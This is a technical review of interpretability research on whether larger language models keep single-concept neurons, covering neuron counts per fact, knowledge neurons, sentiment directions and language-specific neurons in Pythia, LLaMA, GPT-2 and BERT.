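Both results can be true because a probe and an ablation measure different things. Suppose a small model has one neuron that is active on all French text and nothing else, and a large model has forty such neurons that contribute equally. A one-neuron probe scores a perfect F1 in either model, but removing one neuron takes away everything these neurons contribute in the small model and only a fortieth of it in the large one. The probe finds the smallest set of neurons from which an observer can recognise French, but the model may use many more. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that duplicate the ones it has already selected. Finding them all would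 require repeatedly removing the selected neurons and probing again.

The forty-fold fall in effect is close to the 43-fold rise in the number of neurons. We would expect this if a constant share of neurons handled French and all of them contributed equally, but two neurons in two models are too little evidence to confirm that. The larger model might instead have split French into finer concepts, so that each neuron matters only for some French passages. It also has 32 layers instead of six, so later layers have more opportunity to compensate for the ablated neuron. Ablating groups of French neurons in both models would help distinguish these explanations.

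Removing the fact neurons had even less effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, the model's ability to answer questions about these facts barely changed. They thought either the model had already computed the fact in an earlier layer or other neurons carried the same information.

Not all single-neuron effects shrink as models grow. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in which masking as few as three "critical neurons" made a model collapse. The paper appears to count more kinds of units than hidden MLP neurons, since it puts the share of critical neurons at around one in a hundred million, and a 70-billion-parameter model has only a few million MLP neurons. The critical neurons are not concept neurons, because masking them ruins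 the model's performance on every task. But they show that a large model isn't automatically robust to losing a few units, so the small effect of the French neuron in Pythia-6.9B is specific to French rather than general to large models.

### The argument that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the French ablation on the 70M, 1B and 6.9B Pythia models and again found a smaller effect in larger models. They hypothesized from this that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. The ablation doesn't establish this, because removing one French neuron would also matter less if the larger model had more French neurons, each as monosemantic as before.

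They then tried to improve small models by suppressing monosemantic neurons during training. For this they needed a score that they could compute quickly and without labelled concepts. They chose the squared distance of an activation $z$ from the neuron's average $\bar{z}$, divided by the neuron's variance $S^2$:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

An activation three standard deviations from the average scores 9. The score measures how rare an activation is, and it is used to detect monosemantic neurons because they are expected to be inactive on most inputs and respond strongly when their concept appears. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is $(1-p)/p$. Such a neuron scores 99 if it is active on 1 percent of inputs, whether those inputs are all French poems or a mixture of twenty unrelated things.

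The gains from suppressing high-scoring activations were small. BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. The largest of three image classifiers, with 88 million parameters, improved from 85.1 to at most 85.2 percent accuracy. Many changes to training produce gains of this size, so these results are weak evidence for a theory of why scale works.

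Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) disputed the hypothesis in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They compared models using a statistic that Gurnee and colleagues had calculated from each neuron's weights, the size of its input weights multiplied by its bias (the constant added to its score). The reasoning comes from an idealised case in which a model spaces several features evenly around a circle and only one is present at a time. Each feature then partly resembles its neighbours, so the model needs a negative bias to cancel the false signals. The required bias is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −2.4 for eight. Large input weights with strongly negative biases are therefore a sign of crowding.

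By this statistic, monosemanticity did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Pythia-410M looked more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, which fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but Pythia-1B looked less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. Of the three GPT-2 models that Yan and colleagues tested, the two larger ones (774 million and 1.5 billion parameters) looked more monosemantic than the smallest (355 million). GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, looked less monosemantic than all three.

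Yan and colleagues add that comparisons between models may be unreliable because training data and methods differ. This is a fair objection to comparing GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, which come from different developers. It applies less to comparisons within Pythia, although Pythia models also differ in shape (the 1B model has 16 layers, while the smaller 410M model has 24).

The weight statistic measures selectivity only indirectly. The idealised case concerns features packed into the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues say that other causes could produce the same pattern of weights. So the reply shows that the evidence for a decline was weak, but not that monosemanticity is unrelated to size.

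Yan and colleagues argued that developers should encourage monosemanticity. In three GPT-2 models, training on human preferences made the early layers look more monosemantic by the same statistic. They also trained Llama models with a penalty that pushes activations on different inputs apart, which raised the scores of two Llama 2 models on a toxicity test by 12 and 13 points over ordinary preference training. But different inputs can activate different sets of neurons even if every neuron is polysemantic, so separating activations is at best loosely related to monosemanticity. Since one group got better results by inhibiting what it called monosemanticity and the other by encouraging it, neither set of gains is much evidence of what happens naturally as models grow.

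### What a random sample of neurons measures

In the first group's next paper, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing evidence. They drew 1,000 neurons at random from each of six Pythia models with between 70M and 6.9B parameters, and tested them on three of Gurnee and colleagues' feature sets. The sets cover natural languages, programming languages and sources of text, and each has nine classes.

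For each neuron, they averaged $\phi$ over the inputs in each class and took the class with the highest average, which they call the neuron's "relatively monosemantic feature". For one neuron this might be Dutch. Then they compared the scores on inputs from these best classes with the scores on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If $F_{\text{best}}(x)$ is the fraction of scores in the first group that are at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{all}}(x)$ is the same fraction for all the scores, the statistic is the largest gap between the two:

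$$D = \max_x \, \lvert F_{\text{best}}(x) - F_{\text{all}}(x) \rvert$$

A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical, so the neurons respond the same way to their best class as to everything else. Larger values mean the best class stands out more. The statistic fell as the models grew on all three sets of features, apart from an odd result for the 70M model on programming languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less monosemantic.

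This conclusion depends on what a random neuron represents. Suppose every Pythia model had exactly 90 perfect language neurons, ten for each of the nine languages, and its other neurons had nothing to do with language. The table shows how many of the 90 we should expect in a sample of 1,000 neurons.

| Model | Neurons | Sample as a share of all neurons | Language neurons expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
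| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 8.1% | 7.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 327,680 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 524,288 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

The sample from the largest model would most likely contain no language neurons. The statistic would fall with model size even though the number and selectivity of language neurons stayed the same, because they would make up a smaller share of the model.

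The choice of test concepts can also hide specialisation. Larger models learn more concepts, and a neuron that responds only to organic chemistry will look unselective in a test that covers only nine European languages. Randomly sampled neurons could therefore become more monosemantic as models grow and still score lower, if more of them specialise in concepts that the test leaves out.

The statistic should have stayed level if the same share of neurons responded to these languages, just as selectively, in larger models. Either the share fell or the neurons became less selective for these classes. The same paper has evidence that favours the first explanation, at least for natural languages. Wang and colleagues used sparse probing to find the ten best language neurons in each model, and these neurons had high F1 scores at every size, even as the typical neuron had less and less to do with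 language.

A second measure in the paper, the "false killing rate", has the same weakness. It is the fraction of high-scoring activations that occur on inputs outside a neuron's best class. The rate rose with model size, but it varies even more with the list of concepts. When Wang and colleagues singled out the top 1 percent of activations in the 70M model, the rate was 5.2 percent for natural languages, 21.8 percent for sources of text and 67 percent for programming languages. They acknowledge that their analysis relies heavily on the quality of the feature sets. Of the 37 neurons that predicted a programming language with an F1 above 0.9, 21 were for Python and none were for HTML or XML, which often contain long stretches of ordinary prose.

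They also trained new Pythia models with a penalty on high $\phi$ scores, for a tenth of the usual number of steps. On three question-answering tests with no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by about 2 percent relative to the ordinary models. At 410M, randomly dropping activations during training gave the same average gain. On an easier set of science questions, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. The penalty also applies to the output of whole transformer blocks, which consists of coordinates of the residual stream, so these results provide little evidence about MLP neurons.

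### Do newer model families show the same trend?

Pythia is an old family of small models, and its neurons lack the gates that most current models use. No one appears to have repeated Gurnee and colleagues' full sweep of k across several sizes of a newer family, so their trend remains unconfirmed outside Pythia. Recent studies cover parts of the question.

Probes generally work better on larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. The probes succeeded on 13.4 percent of 67 datasets in Pythia-14m and on 94 percent in Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor of success. This shows that grammaticality is easier to read from larger models, but not that fewer neurons encode it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) makes the same distinction.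 Probes given all of a model's raw activations did so well that they left little room for improvement, which the paper takes as evidence that the concepts are present in distributed form. It argues that single-feature probes better test whether a method localizes them.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses sparse probes to compare neurons with transcoder features in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Transcoders are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output through a larger set of rarely active features. The neurons matched or beat the transcoder on every model tested, although researchers had built transcoders because they expected neurons to be too polysemantic to be useful. Sparse probing of neurons therefore still works on gated models much newer than Pythia.

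The transcoders did better at recognising two-word phrases. The results also revealed a flaw in the method, because a neuron can separate the test examples almost perfectly and still respond mainly to something else. For 1,500 phrases, probes on neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that a text with the phrase outscored a text without it almost 99 percent of the time. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly, it contained the right phrase in close to 0 percent of cases, compared with 75.6 percent for transcoder features.

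This affects how we should read the Pythia results for compound words, where the number of neurons needed hardly changed with model size. Like the neurons for "social security", those neurons also fire on many unrelated phrases. The stable scores show that a few neurons are enough to pick out "prime factors" in a test at any size, but not whether any model has a neuron dedicated to it. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 2.8 million neurons, the strongest passage did contain the right phrase for 20.1 percent of phrases. That fits the prediction that adding experts makes room for dedicated neurons, though the comparison is between different designs rather than different sizes of one design.

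The closest thing to a size trend in a newer family comes from a different part of the study, where Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the transcoder features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features produced 57.9 percent of all feature activity in the 1B model, 63.8 percent at 4B, 73.7 percent at 12B and 82.8 percent at 27B. The share rose much less in Qwen 3, from 47.1 percent at 1.7B to 57.7 percent at 14B, and nearly all of that increase came between the two smallest models.

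If neurons became more mixed as models grew, we might expect transcoders to match them less often, so the Gemma figures count mildly against Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. But the Gemma transcoders had the same number of features at every model size, while the number of neurons per layer tripled, which by itself makes matches more common. A match also shows only that the transcoder learned the same unit as the model, and if that neuron is polysemantic, the matching feature may be too.

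## Do larger models store a fact in fewer neurons or in more?

In the Pythia models, removing the single neurons that best tracked a fact, such as a person's occupation, barely changed the models' answers. Researchers usually look for the neurons a model uses to recall a fact by asking it a question, such as what the capital of Ireland is, and measuring how individual neurons affect the probability of the right answer.

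Larger models know more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that factual recall improved steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 79 percent of the variation between models.

In a model filled to capacity, facts also have to share neurons. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models with up to half a billion parameters on invented biographies, and none stored more than 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter. A neuron has 1,024 input and output weights in Pythia-70M and 8,192 in Pythia-6.9B. If each weight stored 2 bits, a neuron would have room for about 2,000 bits in the small model and 16,000 in the large one. Recording which of 300 universities someone attended takes about 8 bits, so one neuron's weights could hold about 250 such facts in the small model and 2,000 in the large one.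 This limits how many neurons can be dedicated to a single fact, but a fact could still involve any number of shared neurons.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave an early and influential answer of about four neurons per fact. They studied BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words and has 36,864 neurons. They wrote each fact in several ways with the answer left blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored the neurons with integrated gradients. If $\bar{a}$ is a neuron's normal activation and $P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when its activation is $a$, the score is

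$$\text{score} = \bar{a} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(t\bar{a})}{\partial a} \, dt = P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$$

A neuron's score is how much the answer's probability would drop if only that neuron were turned off. The researchers estimated this drop in 20 steps. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.50 normally and 0.44 with the neuron off, the neuron's score is 0.06.

For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. They then discarded neurons that they had kept for too few of the wordings, since those probably responded to a particular word or sentence pattern. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, or about 0.01 percent of the model's neurons.

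Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. With a similar number of neurons chosen by activation alone, both changes were under 2 percent. The neurons were also fairly selective. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different types shared 0.09.

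Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each type of fact until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so their figure of four neurons cannot show whether the count changes with model size.

The measured effects on the answer are modest. A 29 percent fall takes a probability from 0.50 to about 0.36. One possible reason is that a model can store the same fact in more than one place. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found separate sets of neurons that supported the same fact, so the model could recall it as long as one set was active. A method that scores neurons one at a time will tend to miss such sets.

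### The same search finds grammar

The search used to find knowledge neurons works equally well on grammar, which suggests that these neurons aren't specific to knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search to the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron turned up for every noun they paired with "these" or "those" and for none they paired with "this" or "that".

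Switching off the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search for the neuron had used only the four original words. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but appears more often before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons encode which words tend to occur together, and that this does not amount to knowledge.

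They also found that suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2 percent of BERT's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite earlier tests by Yao and colleagues on two other models, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases. These small groups of neurons therefore have a measurable effect, but it is usually too weak to decide the answer.

Niu and colleagues also ran their search on larger models, which allows a rough comparison of how many neurons they found for grammar in each. LLaMA-2 7B has nearly ten times as many neurons as the GPT-2 model they used.

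| What the neurons track | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine reflexives ("himself") | 5 | 3 |
| Feminine reflexives ("herself") | 5 | 5 |
| Singular reflexives | 2 | 3 |
| Plural reflexives | 2 | 4 |
| Singular nouns after words like "that" | 14 | 7 |
| Plural nouns after words like "those" | 16 | 10 |

The count falls in three rows, rises in two and stays the same in one. The share falls in all six because no count rises anywhere near tenfold. This is weak evidence about scale, because the models come from different developers and the researchers chose the final neurons partly by testing candidates by hand. Still, there is no sign here that the larger model uses many more neurons for grammar.

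### A fact's neurons depend on the wording

Dai and colleagues assumed that every wording of a question draws on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. For each fact, they found the neurons for every wording separately and calculated a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

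If three wordings give the same four neurons, the score is 1. If each wording gives four neurons and only one neuron appears twice, there are 11 different neurons and the score is 0.09.

Using Dai and colleagues' method and a fixed threshold, Chen and colleagues classed 44 percent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 60 percent in LLaMA-2 and 84 percent in LLaMA-3. These facts had average consistency scores of only 0.03 or 0.04. Even the facts classed as consistent averaged about 0.2, so most of the neurons for a typical "consistent" fact were identified with only one wording of it.

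The number of neurons per fact then depends on how many ways we ask about it. A fact might have four neurons for any one wording of a question and dozens across all wordings. If the neurons vary more with wording in larger models, the total could rise with scale even if each wording still involved only four.

Model size can't explain most of the apparent trend in the three percentages. LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B are almost the same size, yet the proportion of inconsistent facts rises by 24 points between them. When the researchers used a threshold that adapts to each model's scores, the figures became 59, 79 and 77 percent, and the rise between the LLaMA models disappeared. The remaining difference is between GPT-2 and two much larger models, which also come from another developer and were trained on different data.

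Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts. In LLaMA-3, when they deleted the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the deletion scored only 0.04 for carrying over to other wordings. Deleting the neurons for all the wordings raised this score to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The score for leaving unrelated facts intact also fell from 0.90 to 0.50, so the neurons that cover every wording of a fact evidently have other uses too.

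Facts may be stored more compactly in units other than neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) erased private information from a model either through neurons or through features that a separate method had learned from the model. Erasing it through features scored about 0.7 on generalization and raised perplexity by a third as much as erasing it through neurons, which scored 0.2.

### Neurons that steer the prediction

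Another objection is that knowledge neurons may not store anything about a particular fact. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes the roles of 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Five of them usually fire together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and".

Balogh then repeated Dai and colleagues' method in that layer on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-ranked neurons for a prompt belonged to the group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of the neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. We wouldn't expect this if they stored individual facts, because the neurons for France's capital should differ from those for the chemical symbol for gold.

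Niu and colleagues' results for the same model support this. Their search returned five GPT-2 neurons for masculine reflexives, and three of them (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer) are among the five that Balogh found pushing towards common words. A search for facts and a search for grammatical gender therefore found some of the same general-purpose neurons.

Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh's explanation is that attention has already brought the answer into the residual stream, and the neurons shift the prediction away from it. In a separate test, the combined output of the layer's less readable neurons ranked the right word in the top ten for only 18 of 160 prompts. It worked for "300,000 km per second" but ranked "Paris" 6,092nd for a prompt about France.

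Balogh's 8-point rise is hard to interpret because, by Dai and colleagues' formula, turning off only one neuron with a high positive score must lower the probability of the answer. The rise is possible only if the top 20 include neurons with large negative scores, if the neurons interact when all 20 are off, or if the scores are poor estimates. Balogh searched only the last layer, and a ranking returns a top 20 even in a layer that stores no facts, so the experiment doesn't rule out fact neurons in earlier layers of GPT-2. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

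These results weaken the case that a high attribution score identifies where a model stores a fact. They concern selectivity and the joint effect of 20 neurons in one small model, so they don't show whether larger models store a fact in fewer neurons or in more.

### One neuron for a name, many for a fact

Some neurons do seem to be specific to one person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to a name regardless of what the prompt asks about it. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured each neuron's activation $z$ at the end of the name, in standard deviations from its usual level. They ranked neurons by

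$$S = \frac{(\text{average of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron that averages 8 and varies by 2 scores 32, while one that averages 8 but varies by 8 scores 8. The top neuron for each name therefore responds both strongly and reliably.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same across most misspellings and rephrasings of his name. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12 on their scale, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 popular names, 131 had a neuron that passed this kind of test.

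Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the name's neuron to a high value. They tested 109 questions that the model could already answer with the name present. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five predictions 63 percent of the time when they activated the name's own neuron, compared with 2 percent when they activated another name's neuron. Activating several neurons instead of one helped with only one more name.

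These single-neuron effects are large, but the interventions were also extreme. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution instead of just removing it. When activating neurons, the researchers chose the best strength for each name from a range of up to 200 times the normal shift. The neurons are also not perfectly selective. The search returned one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan.

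A neuron for Obama is different from a neuron for a fact about him. It seems to help the model recognise that a question is about him, but the model still has to find his wife's name or his birthplace. Yona and colleagues suggest that the neuron gives access to facts that other parts of the model store in distributed form. Recognising the subject can therefore depend heavily on one neuron even if recalling each fact takes many.

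The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. All seven have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether larger models rely more or less on these neurons.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied the later part of the process by switching neurons off and examining what each one adds to the residual stream. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are usually spread across many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that a person can still understand how the model recalls it.

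For example, a model might complete "The capital of Ireland is" using neurons for Ireland, capital cities and Dublin. None of these neurons would encode the whole fact, and each would help with many other facts. This would explain why Chen and colleagues damaged unrelated facts when they deleted enough neurons to erase one fact. It would also mean that a fact stored in more neurons isn't necessarily harder to understand, if the additional neurons represent concepts we can recognise.

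### Attention heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

The most direct claim about model size and factual recall concerns attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer, rather than neurons. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to destroy 80 percent of a model's accuracy on simple facts. The test used two sets of facts, one specific to each model and one limited to facts that all three sizes in a family knew. The last column gives the number of heads removed for the shared facts as a proportion of all heads.

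| Model | Total heads | Removed, model's own facts | Removed, shared facts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 | 13% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several attention heads share some of their computation. On this view, attention design matters more than size, and large models with grouped-query attention could be easier to analyse than small ones without it.

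The comparison can't establish this because the model families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. Sharing components also changes what counts as one unit, because removing one in Qwen2.5 disrupts six or seven heads at once. A fair test would compare otherwise matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

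The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B are also inconsistent. The paper's table gives one head, but the text gives both one and eight. If the right number is one, the count doesn't change with size in Qwen2.5. If it is eight, recall becomes more concentrated between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is the "phase transition" that Venkatesh describes. Another of the paper's experiments makes eight more plausible. Removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 of the 0.5B model cut its accuracy by 77 percent, from about 54 percent to 12.7 percent. Removing a single head in layer 4 is unlikely to do more damage than that.

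In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in layer 0, the first layer. Removing that layer's heads cut accuracy on facts by 97 percent in the 1.5B model and 93 percent in the 7B model. A head in layer 0 was also the critical one when these models had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something, a task that requires no stored facts. Layer 0 may do basic processing that the later layers depend on, in which case removing its heads would ruin most abilities. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no such damage, but this doesn't show that the damage from layer 0 is specific to facts. To show that, we would need to know whether the model could still predict ordinary text without layer 0's heads.

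The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison between sizes, and the result depends on which facts are tested. From the 1.4B model to the 6.9B model, the number of heads fell from 36 to 4 on each model's own list of facts but rose from 50 to 93 on the shared facts. These results are compatible because only 84 of the 357 facts on the larger model's own list are shared, so removing four heads could destroy most of the harder facts while leaving the easy, shared ones largely intact.

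### The missing count

It is still unknown whether larger models store a fact in fewer neurons or in more, because no one appears to have counted the neurons per fact at several sizes of one model family with the same method. The per-token counts by inneratom-ai use one method across 23 models, but they include every neuron the model needs for any purpose, not only those that store a fact.

The indirect evidence slightly favours the view that larger models store a fact in more neurons. The neurons for a given fact were less consistent in the LLaMA models than in GPT-2, and Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually involve many neurons in modern models. Neither result separates the effect of size from other differences between those models and GPT-2 or BERT. Even if the number of neurons per fact grows with size, it could still become a smaller share of the model's neurons if the total grows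 faster.

Researchers already have most of what they need for a proper test. They could rank neurons by their effect on an answer, then find the smallest group whose removal halves the answer's probability for every wording of the question. Repeating this across the Pythia models would give the number of neurons in the group, and their share of the model's neurons, at each size. Testing other facts after the removal would show how selective the group is. The test would need to use facts that every model answers correctly, since Venkatesh's two sets of facts gave opposite trends in the same models.

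## Do sentiment and languages keep neurons of their own in larger models?

In the toy models, frequently active features were the most likely to have neurons of their own. Every passage is in some language and many express approval or disapproval, while any one fact matters in very little text. Sentiment and languages should therefore be good candidates for dedicated neurons in models of any size.

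### One unit for sentiment

The best-known example comes from a recurrent network, not a transformer. A recurrent network processes text one step at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers forward as its memory. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with 4,096 memory units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It processed one byte (roughly a character) at a time and was trained only to predict the next byte, without labels for which reviews were positive.

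Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier on the memory's final state, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. One unit stood out among those that contributed most. On IMDB film reviews, its values fell into two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. The researchers concluded that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

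The unit also affected what the network wrote. Holding its value at 1 during generation produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and holding it at −1 produced complaints. The complaints sometimes included a positive sentence, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

A later critique, *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the unit barely hurt a sentiment classifier and could even help it. A classifier using 100 random units also did better than one using only the sentiment unit. Sentiment could therefore be read from one unit, but many others carried the same information. This may also be true of French in the larger Pythia model.

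Radford and colleagues could not say why sentiment had ended up in one unit. They suggested that sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the text of a review, and that the gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage the network to keep concepts in single units. They looked for the unit at only one model size, so their result doesn't show how scale affects localization.

### From a unit to a direction

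A transformer's residual stream has no such gates, and there is little reason to expect one of its coordinates to represent sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction instead. They put positive and negative adjectives into the sentence "I thought this movie was ___", recorded the stream at the adjective, and took the direction from the negative average to the positive one. Four other methods gave similar directions. In GPT-2 Small, any two had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones scored at most 0.02. None of the directions was concentrated in a few coordinates.

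To test whether the model uses the direction, they removed it from the stream. In the simplest version, for a stream vector $x$ and a sentiment direction $d$ of length 1, this means

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\, d$$

Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent on film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. Nearly half of the loss came from commas alone, where the model seems to store a summary of the preceding clause.

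A neuron whose output vector is close to $d$ changes the sentiment that later layers read. In GPT-2 Small, a few neurons had output vectors much closer to $d$ than the rest. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another responds to negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", and a third to "but" after "not bad". Each handles one small part of working out sentiment, and none is a general sentiment neuron. These are hand-picked examples from one small model, and Tigges and colleagues did not count how many such neurons it has.

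On this evidence, transformers represent sentiment as a direction that many neurons write to, rather than as the activity of one neuron. Size doesn't explain the change, since Radford and colleagues' network had roughly 80 million parameters and GPT-2 Small has about 85 million outside its token vectors. The two models differ far more in design and training data.

The sentiment direction persists as models grow. In all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues fit a direction to one set of adjectives and used it to separate other adjectives and verbs by sentiment almost perfectly in most layers. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar results by Di Palma and colleagues, who could read sentiment with simple linear classifiers across model sizes in the LLaMA family. These results show that sentiment stays easy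 to read, but they don't show how many neurons write to the direction, because it can be equally easy to read with few or many.

A single direction may also be too few to represent sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction could be split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations* tests a related idea. It describes the same event positively and negatively in different kinds of use, to see whether the use changes the representation in ways that a shared direction misses.

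### Finding language neurons by entropy

The evidence for dedicated neurons is stronger for languages than for sentiment. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the method that most later studies use. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through a model and recorded how often each neuron was active. In gated models, they counted a neuron as active whenever its gate was positive, however strong the activation.

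If a neuron is active on a fraction $p_k$ of the tokens in language $k$, the method rescales these fractions so that they add up to 1, and then computes their entropy:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the activity and highest when all languages account for equal amounts. Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

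| Neuron | Active on French | Active on Spanish | Active on Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 3% | 0.79 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| D | 6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 |

Neuron A is a French neuron, B responds to both Romance languages, and C responds similarly to all the languages. D has the same entropy as A but is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues exclude neurons like D by requiring a neuron to be active on a minimum fraction of tokens in at least one language. This minimum was 51.5 percent in the largest model. They then label the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific and assign each one to every language in which it passes the minimum.

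The neurons labelled for a language do affect the model's use of it. GPT-4 rated LLaMA-2 70B's answers to Chinese questions at 4.30 out of 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the rating to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were less separate. Switching off the French neurons lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as far as switching off the Spanish neurons did (2.01). Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

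Activating language neurons also changes which language a model answers in. LLaMA-2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 percent of the time, but 99 percent of the time when Tang and colleagues raised its Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text. All of these effects come from whole groups of neurons, so we can't tell from them how much any single neuron matters.

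### What a fixed 1 percent leaves open

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, or about 1 percent of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Both this total and the constant share across model sizes result from the 1 percent cut-off.

Some results, such as how the labelled neurons are divided between languages, could still vary with model size. The table sums the per-layer counts that Tang and colleagues give for three LLaMA-2 models. The last row divides the total for all seven languages by the number of labelled neurons, assuming exactly 1 percent were labelled.

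| Neurons assigned to | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 161 | 836 |
| Chinese | 583 | 1,168 | 5,153 |
| French | 1,022 | 1,583 | 6,082 |
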